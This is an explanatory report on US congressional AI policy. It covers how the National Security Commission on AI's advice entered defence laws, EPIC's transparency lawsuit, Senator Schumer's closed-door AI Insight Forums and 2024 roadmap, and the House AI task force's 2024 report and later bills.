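In September 2021 Langevin and Stefanik persuaded the House Armed Services Committee to adopt 11 amendments to the next defence bill based on the commission's advice. The count comes from Langevin's office, as reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. It covers the bill before the House and Senate had negotiated the final text, so the 11 cannot be added to the 19.

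President Biden signed the final version of the 2022 National Defense Authorization Act on 27 December 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists several provisions close to what the commission had asked for. They required the Defense Department to set performance goals for its use of AI, teach senior leaders about new technology and make it easier for AI companies to win contracts.

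Section 247 of the law was more unusual because it required the Defense Secretary to tell the defence committees whether the department would carry out each recommendation in the final report that concerned it. The Secretary had to give a plan for each recommendation the department accepted and a reason for each one it rejected. The department had to report at least once a year for fiscal 2022 and 2023. Congress has placed no such duty on anyone who receives advice from the National AI Advisory Committee.

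The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the largest law to overlap with the commission's advice. It provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly as incentives to build factories in the United States. It also wrote into law a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, instead of the separate National Technology Foundation that the commission had wanted, and authorised $10 billion for regional technology hubs, which resemble the innovation clusters in the final report. The commission deserves only a small share of the credit for the Act. Senators had proposed the chip incentives in 2020, chipmakers lobbied hard for them, and a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 strengthened the case for them more than the commission's report did.

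The defence law for fiscal 2023, passed that December, reflected the commission's work in two more places. It required the White House budget office to consider the commission's guidelines on responsible AI when writing rules for agencies. It also created a Cyber and Digital Service Academy in the Defense Department. The academy is a scholarship programme at existing universities whose students then work for the department, whereas the commission had wanted a new university for the whole government.

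### An AI centre and a White House council

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is the clearest example of advice that became law. The Pentagon set it up in 2018 to spread AI across the armed services, and placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. That December, he told a House subcommittee that the centre would help carry out the commission's recommendations.

The commissioners soon decided that the centre was too low in the hierarchy to do its job, and in 2020 they recommended that its director report to the top of the department. Langevin and Stefanik took up the proposal, and Congress included it in the defence law for fiscal 2021, as MeriTalk reported. The same law let the director sign contracts without going through another office, according to Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America’s Dominance in AI* (2021), but it capped new contracts at $75 million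 a year.

The change cost little and affected one department, and the committees that write the defence law had full authority over it, but Congress could not make it last. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which still reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

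NSCAI's proposal for a Technology Competitiveness Council failed. In its October 2020 interim report, the commission argued that decisions about security, the economy and science were made too separately, and proposed a White House council and a technology adviser to bring them together. In its final report, it recommended that the Vice President lead the council, write a national technology strategy and ensure that agencies follow it.

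Neither Congress nor President Biden created the council. Presidents prefer to arrange their own staff, and Biden had already raised his science adviser to the cabinet in January 2021. The defence committees could not easily create it because trade, research and industry lay mostly outside their jurisdiction. Congress did adopt part of the idea in the CHIPS and Science Act, which told the White House science office to produce a national science and technology strategy but gave no official with the Vice President's standing the job of enforcing it.

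### Why this commission reached the statute book

Bajraktari seems to have expected this pattern. Soon after the final report, he told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months to promote its easier recommendations and would try to get specific proposals into the next defence bill. He hoped the White House and Congress would take charge of the "big moves".

The recommendations that were easier to enact concerned defence, where both parties accept that the government should direct what happens because it is the one using the technology. They could also be added to the annual defence bill, which remains a main route for AI legislation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence law for fiscal 2026.

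The third advantage was that Langevin and Stefanik, who had helped create the commission, were by 2021 the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee responsible for military technology. They heard the commissioners' testimony in March of that year and offered the amendments in September. The Future of Defense Task Force had reported too late for the 2020 bill, whereas NSCAI had been sending draft text since March 2020.

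The commission's proposals did much worse when they needed the support of other committees. It asked Congress for a new education act on the scale of the one passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and for easier immigration for highly skilled workers. The House passed a green card exemption for some scientists with advanced degrees in February 2022, but negotiators dropped it from what became the CHIPS and Science Act. Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, who co-wrote the House's 2018 white paper on AI, sponsored a bill for the digital reserve corps, but it didn't become law either.

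NSCAI may deserve less credit than this record suggests. Langevin and Stefanik might have written many of the same Pentagon provisions without a commission, and NSCAI may have mainly supplied the text and the authority. That would have helped a busy subcommittee without changing what Congress wanted.

### The targets for 2025 and after

The commission set two targets for 2025. The Defense Department was to have the foundations for widespread use of AI, and the armed forces were to be "AI-ready". The table lists these targets with three of the commission's other goals.

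| Goal | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations for widespread military use of AI: shared digital systems, trained staff, faster buying | 2025 | Partly met |
| Armed forces ready for AI-enabled warfare | 2025 | Not demonstrated |
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research | 2026 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Three times as many national AI research institutes | None | Met by 2023, when the total reached 25, up from seven in 2020 |
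| Public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, also from Russia and China | None | Met by the United States and, in a joint statement of November 2024, by China; not by Russia |

The department had some success with the first military target. It has a senior AI office, and in December 2025 it gave its roughly three million personnel access to commercial AI models through one website. But access to a chatbot falls far short of the redesigned operations and buying processes the commissioners described.

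Readiness is harder to judge because the commission did not set a single test for it, but it called the shortage of digital talent the greatest obstacle. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet defined who belonged to its AI workforce. Without that definition the Pentagon could not count those workers, so it is unlikely to have filled the shortage two years later.

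Congress also set a slower timetable than the commission. The defence law for fiscal 2022 required training in new technology for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives, but allowed five years, until late December 2026. Congress did not require an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials until the fiscal 2026 law, several years after the commission first urged the department's leaders to run a similar body.

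Federal spending on AI research never came close to the commission's target. The government reported about $3 billion a year in civilian AI research spending in 2023 and 2024, when the commission had called for $4 billion and then $8 billion. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking Congress to reach $32 billion.

### EPIC's lawsuit

EPIC, the advocacy group that forced the commission to open its meetings, asked the Defense Department in February 2019 for the commission's records, its first report and access to its meetings. The department refused to expedite the request. In September EPIC sent a similar request to the commission, and it sued sixteen days later. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing an agenda or minutes.

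EPIC first asked for an order to speed up the release of documents. Judge Trevor McFadden refused in October 2019 because EPIC had not shown that delay would cause irreparable harm. The court then had to decide whether the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records of federal agencies, covered the commission. The government argued that it did not, because the commission only gave advice and had no independent authority.

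On 3 December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC. McFadden relied on the wording of the two laws. The Freedom of Information Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had placed the commission in that branch and called it an independent establishment. Trump's objection when he signed the defence law did not change its wording. The same law created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and expressly exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, so Congress evidently knew how to exempt a commission and had not exempted this one.

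The government next argued that FACA could not apply to a body that counted as an agency and that, even if it could, the commission fell under FACA's exemption for panels of permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden rejected both arguments in June 2020. He reasoned that the commissioners were temporary, because the commission itself was, and that they worked intermittently between their other jobs. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

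The commission began releasing documents in January 2020, and EPIC lists 14 batches over the following 13 months. It also lists releases from the Pentagon and three other agencies. The documents included working group papers and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. EPIC drew attention to an internal report that described the "draconian" effects of China's surveillance but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. An outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants. The documents EPIC highlighted are better evidence of the ideas reaching the commission than of misconduct.

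By March 2021 the commission had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commissioners cited these figures as proof of their commitment to transparency, but the public sessions began only after they lost in court. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the parties settled in July 2021. The settlement covered EPIC's legal fees.

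EPIC won the lawsuit, but the commission's final report did not recommend the binding limits on government use of AI that EPIC had asked for in public comments. It proposed assessments, audits and a task force to consider limits later. The commission had also spent more than a year choosing its priorities before outsiders could watch.

### Industry ties and the commission's successor

Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for four companies that sell cloud computing, which most AI systems need. Schmidt had led one of those companies and was a wealthy technology investor. While the commission was working, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Critics had reason to ask whether people with these business ties should advise the government to spend far more on AI and computing.

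Criticism of Schmidt grew sharper after the commission closed. In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. His spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. EPIC's records show that he had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

Horvitz and Moore abstained on two chapters because of possible conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. One covered the foundations of future defence, including the department's digital systems, and the other covered AI innovation, including a national research infrastructure that would buy cloud computing. Their abstentions were a limited remedy, because much of the report argues for more public spending on AI.

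The best defence of the commission's membership is that Congress wanted this expertise and chose most of the members. In 2019 few people outside the large companies had built AI systems at scale. The commission's advice on research computing was also close to that of the National AI Research Resource Task Force, where companies and other private organisations held only a third of the seats. The members' interests may still have had an influence, most of all on what the commission left out, since it asked for no binding rules on AI developers.

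Other critics objected to the commission's whole approach. According to The Batch, they feared that promoting military AI would start an arms race like the nuclear one, and that closer ties between the armed forces and private companies could make conflict more likely. The commissioners thought rivals would develop AI weapons whatever the United States did, and proposed talks with competitors and common standards to reduce the danger.

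When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work, with Bajraktari as its head. SCSP is modelled on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which influenced President Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 election platforms. Its advice has become broader than the commission's. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, for example, proposed a new National Security Act to reorganise the government for competition with China.

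SCSP is a private body, so it does not have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests or hold open meetings under FACA. It also has no official mandate, and no law requires the Pentagon to respond to its recommendations.

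## What did the Senate's AI Insight Forums do, and what followed from them?

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine private meetings on AI with company executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates. They published a policy roadmap in May 2024, and Senate committees approved about a dozen AI bills that summer. None of those bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. A few months later, the next Congress passed a new version of one of them, on intimate images shared without consent.

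### Schumer's plan

Schumer, a New York Democrat, took up AI after ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. It was an unusual step for a majority leader, as Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, pointed out, because leaders normally leave the substance of bills to committees. On 21 June 2023 he presented what he called the SAFE Innovation framework at a Washington think tank. His prepared remarks, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, put innovation first and added four aims that would make it safe:

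- security, which meant keeping dangerous AI from foreign adversaries and criminals, and also protecting workers from losing their livelihoods;
- accountability, with rules against such things as biased hiring and the tracking of children, and credit and payment for people whose work AI companies use;
- foundations, by which he meant democracy, civil rights and above all elections;
- explainability, so that users could learn in simple terms why a system gave a particular answer, without companies having to reveal their algorithms.

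The framework contained no draft law. Schumer said even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask, and much of his speech consisted of such questions, including how to balance private and open AI systems.

Schumer also proposed bringing the leading experts, including sceptics, into one room to debate each other and do "years of work in a matter of months". At an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on unrelated points. Schumer argued that Congress could not develop good policy this way, and that AI would have changed by the time it acted. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills, and he had already asked their chairs to look for proposals that both parties could support.

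Three senators joined him in leading the effort: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who had co-founded the Senate AI Caucus; Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had cosponsored the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017; and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They explained in their later report that AI did not fit the jurisdiction of any single committee. They started with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, one of them classified.

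### The nine forums

The roadmap's appendix lists the people who took part in each forum.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | People listed | Some of the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 31 | Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Investor Marc Andreessen, Derrick Johnson of the civil rights group NAACP |
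| 1 November | The workforce | 15 | Economist Daron Acemoglu, leaders of five unions |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending, health care and policing | 16 | Hoan Ton-That of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Michigan's secretary of state, Utah's lieutenant governor |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Heads of the dating company Match Group and the consumer group Public Knowledge |
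| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Motion Picture Association |
| 6 December | Risks, including "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Alex Karp of Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |

The four senators moderated, and invited every other senator and their staff. More than 65 of the 100 senators came to the first forum, but they could not ask questions. Most of what outsiders know about the sessions comes from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Miller interviewed guests and collected official statements and press reports for the news site Tech Policy Press. The second forum lasted three hours, half the time set aside for the first. At the fourth, 16 guests shared two hours, and some told Miller they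 felt rushed.

Far fewer senators came to the later sessions. Miller names 11 senators besides the hosts who attended at least part of the 8 November forums, and five for 29 November. For 6 December, she names two at the morning forum on risks and five at the afternoon forum on national security. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana is the only Republican on these lists. The lists may be incomplete. Congressional aides also attended, and Mike Capps, the co-founder of the AI company Howso, saw about 80 of them taking notes at the seventh forum. Still, the later forums seem to have reached few of the Republicans whose votes any bill would need.

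### Who was in the room

The Senate's list of forum guests has 174 entries, but five people appear twice, which leaves 169 individuals. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives 165 guests, as do Miller's lists in total. The difference between 174 and 165 comes entirely from the first forum, for which the Senate listed 31 guests and Miller counted 22. Nine organisations each had two people on the Senate's list, such as Meta, with Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg.

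Miller also sorted the 108 guests at the first six forums by sector. Of these, 44 came from industry (41%), nearly 40 from civil society (about 36%) and 14 from universities (13%). The rest included two state officials. Her civil society group includes unions, civil rights organisations and think tanks ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help to fund. Counting think tanks with industry money as industry would raise industry's share. Unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums.

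The mix of guests varied widely between sessions. The Daily Beast's *Chuck Schumer’s AI Summit Is Already a Bust* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests at the first forum, though it called Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt tech CEOs years after both had left those jobs. The workforce forum had more union leaders than technology executives. The national security forum was the most lopsided. Miller counted only three guests out of 21, from the ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice and a union, who could balance the technology and defence companies.

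Several people from the earlier study bodies were guests at the forums. Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, attended the first and last. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former staff director, was listed as a guest for the first two. Rob Portman, who co-founded the Senate AI Caucus and had since left the Senate, attended the national security forum.

### What the guests agreed on

At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. This agreement was too general to settle much. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing ones such as NIST.

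Participants agreed most specifically about funding. According to the four senators, everyone at the second forum wanted federal spending on AI research to reach at least the levels NSCAI had recommended. Many of those guests ran or invested in technology companies or worked at universities, so they had a stake in that funding. The forum also included the heads of the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

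Most guests at the sixth forum thought that AI legislation should include privacy rules. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most also agreed that the company best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it. That could be the company that collected the training data, built the model or turned it into a product. Many also thought that Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, should not cover text that an AI system generates.

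Participants in the seventh forum disagreed about copyright. The actors' union wanted a federal right to control digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association said such a law had to be narrow enough to respect free speech. Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, complained that AI companies had copied news sites on a large scale to train their models.

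Guests at the eighth forum disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI would end in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, put his p(doom) in the double digits. Russell refused to give a figure because he thought the outcome depended on people's decisions. He told Miller that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

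### The argument over closed doors

In mid-June 2023, days before Schumer announced the forums, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, and the youth organisation Encode Justice wrote to him about the private briefings already planned for senators. They supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but asked him to publish the briefing materials, open future meetings to the public, and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes the letter. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg lead CAIDP, and Rotenberg was president of EPIC when it sued NSCAI.

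Schumer closed the first forum to the public and the press. He thought the experts should talk to each other while senators and staff listened, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but called private sessions for the technology giants a "terrible precedent". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away and objected that Congress was inviting the largest companies to give it advice in secret.

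Hawley could point to an alternative, the public hearings on AI that he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were running in a Judiciary subcommittee. They held one the day before the first forum. Some of the witnesses were also forum guests. The witness list in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) includes Altman, Bengio and Russell, as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Senators could therefore still have heard from the industry if the forums had been public. Reporters and rival experts could have checked what the executives told senators, and senators could have questioned them on the record.

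Supporters of the forums valued holding them in private. Capps told Lazzaro that the senators at the seventh forum were well informed and focused, and that nobody was trying to produce a clip for television, as members often do at public hearings on technology. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected little from the first forum but said afterwards that she had learned a lot. Young was surprised at how little senators disagreed about the government's role and protecting workers.

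It is plausible that senators ask better questions without cameras, but there is little evidence for it. Capps attended only one forum, as a guest of the hosts. Senators also risk little by agreeing in private, and Young expected labour issues to cause more division. The forums would have tested this idea better if the senators who agreed there had then voted for the same bills.

The public record is partial. Schumer's staff posted opening remarks and written statements from guests, such as *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap links to statements from the eight later forums but to none from the first, where the most powerful executives spoke. There are no transcripts. For each forum, the four senators published a one-paragraph summary that leaves out who said what. In their summary of the eighth, they wrote that guests varied a great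 deal in their level of concern, but they left out Russell's observation about who was unconcerned.

### The roadmap

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024. The 31-page document makes more than 80 recommendations, by the count of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby (Richards, 2024). Most were requests to Senate committees.

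Its clearest proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, the level that NSCAI had proposed in 2021. The senators encouraged the Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, to draft emergency funding to close the gap. The money would go to research across the science agencies, chip research, NIST and its AI Safety Institute, and programmes that Congress had created in the CHIPS and Science Act but not fully funded. Defence projects would receive additional money.

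The senators were also specific about existing bills on research, business and data. They wanted the Senate to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish a national research computing resource. They spoke well of all or part of five other bills, which dealt with research prizes, software loans for small businesses, statistics on automation and jobs, and a study of gaps in financial regulation. None of the six bills would have put safety duties on AI developers.

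Their wording became much looser on the subjects where companies might face new obligations:

| Subject | What the roadmap asked for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Companies should test their systems and not release any that fail industry standards; committees should consider rules based on what a system can do | Whether testing should be compulsory, which capabilities would trigger it and who would check |
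| Liability | Committees should consider whether the law needs new or clearer standards for developers, deployers and users | Who should pay when an AI product causes harm |
| Privacy | Congress should pass a strong, comprehensive privacy law covering data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary), security, consumer rights, consent and data brokers | Whether the law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue |
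| Artificial general intelligence | Committees should define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and develop a policy | Nearly everything |

The four senators came closer to endorsing regulation on privacy than on any other subject, but they did not address the two disputes that had held up privacy bills for years. In 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by a large majority, but it went no further, partly because California lawmakers did not want it to weaken their state's law. On liability, the roadmap omits the principle that Jain thought most guests had accepted.

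The senators had reasons to be cautious, since they wanted a document that two Democrats and two Republicans could sign and had no jurisdiction over any of these subjects. They also took some positions that industry might not have liked, such as considering a ban on AI for "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour, and working out when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

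### How people received it

Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that technology companies welcomed the roadmap for its light approach to regulation and its promised funding, while civil society groups found it short on detail. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions from both sides, including praise from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum.

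On 20 May a coalition of 53 organisations and advocates, by EPIC's (2024) count, published a reply, *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). The report accused Schumer of giving industry a privileged position and spending a year on consultation when Congress already had enough evidence to act. It collected 206 sources under eleven headings, from racial bias and workplace surveillance to climate change. It also listed $64 million in lobbying by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2023, and more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the industry to Schumer.

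The coalition's report, citing Miller's tracker, put the technology industry's share of participants at 41% for all nine forums. That is exactly her figure after six forums, so it probably omits the last three. The coalition also complained that the forum on high-impact uses had included no critics of police technology, but Miller's account includes a labour leader who challenged Clearview's chief executive on how facial recognition is used against workers and protesters. The coalition was right that the roadmap committed nobody to a binding rule on AI companies. Money and lobbying may have contributed, but the need for Republican signatures is enough to explain it.

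Lawfare reported that Schumer answered critics by saying he had meant the roadmap to inform committees and had never intended it to produce legislation. He hoped the Senate would pass bipartisan bills before the end of 2024. His answer fits his June 2023 statement that committees would remain in charge, but in the same speech he had promised to work very hard on comprehensive legislation. By May 2024 he no longer planned a single large bill. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, quote him telling a conference that month that different committees would turn parts of the roadmap into law.

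### What happened to the bills

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee, which Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota chaired, approved three bills on AI in elections. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and another would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements made with AI. The third, which was the least controversial, would have provided for voluntary guidelines to help state and local election offices. At the meeting, Schumer said that the roadmap supported action like this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer leads bipartisan charge to devote $32 billion for guidance on AI*.

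At the end of July the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved a larger group of bills. Schumer praised both the next day, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*. The Commerce Committee's bills included:

- the CREATE AI Act;
- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law;
- the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar, which would have required companies to report on high-impact systems and certify that the most critical ones met standards;
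- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, from Ted Cruz and Klobuchar, against intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones.

The Homeland Security Committee approved Gary Peters and Thom Tillis's PREPARED for AI Act, which would have set rules for the AI that federal agencies buy and use. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Schumer also urged the Senate to give agencies clear guidelines for managing AI.

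The bills then stalled. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but Republicans objected to the election bills, which some of them saw as limits on political speech. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, opposed much of the rest as the start of heavy regulation. Without unanimous agreement, each bill would have taken days of debate and needed 60 votes, and Schumer's majority had only 51. Republicans also controlled the House. After they won the Senate and the presidency in November 2024, they had little reason to compromise in the last weeks of the old Congress.

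Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on a bipartisan package. Their resistance was probably the main cause, since he could not have passed these bills without their votes. But as majority leader he chose what came to the floor, and he did not force votes on the election bills that he had called one of the Senate's "highest priorities" for 2024. He used most of the year's remaining floor time for other business, including confirming judges. Putting the bills to a vote would have taken several days and might have failed, but it would have shown the public which senators opposed them.

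Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the closed sessions. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need for them, so senators felt little pressure to act. But Senators Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings in the same period, and their September 2023 proposal for a licensing system for advanced AI, overseen by an independent body, did not become law either. Public hearings may be necessary to build support, but in 2024 they were not enough to overcome some senators' opposition to new rules.

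### What Congress enacted

The working group's earliest success was small and came five months before its roadmap. In October 2023 the four senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which called for "bug bounties" (rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems), studies of military AI and data sharing, and a report on AI in finance. That December, Congress put versions of the bug bounties and the military study into the defence law.

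The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which advanced furthest, passed the Senate in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, both chambers passed it by the end of April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the AI laws that came out of the earlier study bodies, it directly imposes a duty on private companies, though on platforms rather than AI developers.

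The roadmap had asked committees to consider legislation on this problem, but the forums deserve little credit for the bill. Cruz's interest did not depend on them, parents and victims campaigned for the bill, and Melania Trump supported it in 2025. In July 2024, the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but the House let it expire.

Congress did not provide the emergency spending or pass the comprehensive privacy law, and the three election bills expired along with the rest of the committees' work.

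### The dispute returns in 2026

Hickok and Rotenberg published their article on 30 November 2026, while Senate Democrats were debating who should lead their new majority in January. They asked the next leader not to repeat Schumer's "consequential mistake". They point out that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which Rotenberg testified, held public hearings on matters of national security, and they think the Senate could do the same for AI.

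Their case rests partly on how much public opinion has changed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In NBC's exit polls for the November election, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 2024 roadmap mentions data centres once, in a request for better statistics on their energy use.

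In 2023 Schumer could argue that senators needed to learn the subject before the public debate began. But the next leader will take over after three more years of hearings, reports and bills, when many voters already have firm views. Some private meetings will still make sense, especially on classified evidence or security flaws that attackers could exploit. For other meetings, the 2023 letter suggests that the Senate should at least publish what senators are told and let the public attend.

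## What did the House AI task force recommend, and what has Congress done with it?

In December 2024 a task force of 24 House members, 12 from each party, published 89 recommendations on AI. The members wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, each in its own field. They left open whether federal law should override state AI laws and what the government should require of companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

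In 2026 the task force's chair, California Republican Jay Obernolte, and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan proposed answers to both questions. They first released a long draft bill for comment, then introduced a shorter one, the FRONTIER Act. The House has not voted on it.

### Ten months and one long report

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, created the task force in February 2024, two months after the last Senate forum. Each named 12 members. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company before entering politics, led it with co-chair Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree. The members also included Bill Foster, Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, who had all led earlier AI work in the House.

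The members consulted more than 100 researchers, officials, lawyers and executives, largely in private. Unlike Schumer's forums, the task force had a fixed membership, so its members could negotiate a text. They ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the left of her party, to Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican in the conservative Freedom Caucus. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) described the report as a consensus product. Members of both parties could therefore support its contents, but it was vague on subjects where they disagreed.

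The House AI task force published its report on 17 December 2024. It contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), which also collects 15 responses from outside experts and organisations. The chapters cover government use of AI, state laws, privacy, national security, research, civil rights, education and work, copyright, fake content, open models, energy, small business, farming, health care and finance. Unlike the Senate roadmap, the report set no target for research spending.

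When the report came out, the House had only a few working days left that year. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* called quick action unlikely and reported that Obernolte did not know what would become of the task force. The Congress ended 17 days later, and Johnson did not reappoint the task force, so Obernolte and Lieu had to promote the report as individual members.

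### Why the members preferred sector-by-sector rules

The members recommended what they called a sectoral approach. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee AI in medical devices, for example, and banking regulators would oversee AI in lending. They advised Congress to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or only a new version of one that existing law covered. Congress could then legislate in steps instead of writing one comprehensive law. Will Hurd and Robin Kelly had given similar advice in 2018.

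Obernolte has often argued that it is easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration about AI than to teach a new AI agency everything it would need to know about patient safety. The argument is strong where harm depends on how people use AI. A faulty diagnostic tool and an unfair lending algorithm need different tests, and existing regulators already know how to judge outcomes.

The task force's approach is weaker for companies that build general-purpose models. One model may both answer medical questions and write software, and no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself. If it helps someone build a weapon, or escapes its developer's control, the problem is not specific to one industry. The FRONTIER Act is mostly an attempt to fill this gap.

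According to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), the task force was meant to detail the regulatory standards and congressional actions that AI required. Many of its recommendations were too general for that. The task force asked Congress to support, monitor or explore something, which gave committees little to turn into a bill. The table lists some of the more definite recommendations alongside later events.

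| Subject | What the task force recommended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and energy | The customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost | The House passed a bill in September 2026 under which state regulators would have to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power |
| Sexual deepfakes | Victims should have the tools to respond | President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025 |
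| Education and work | More AI teaching, training for teachers and better data on the AI workforce | Obernolte and Trahan included a long section on these subjects in their June 2026 draft |
| State laws | A study of the rules that already apply to AI in each sector | Members proposed to override state laws in 2025 and 2026; none of the proposals became law |
| Dangerous capabilities | An assessment of whether AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers directly |

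The task force deserves little credit for the first two. The Senate had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act when the report came out, and rising electricity bills gave members of Congress a separate reason to act on data centres.

### The two questions it left open

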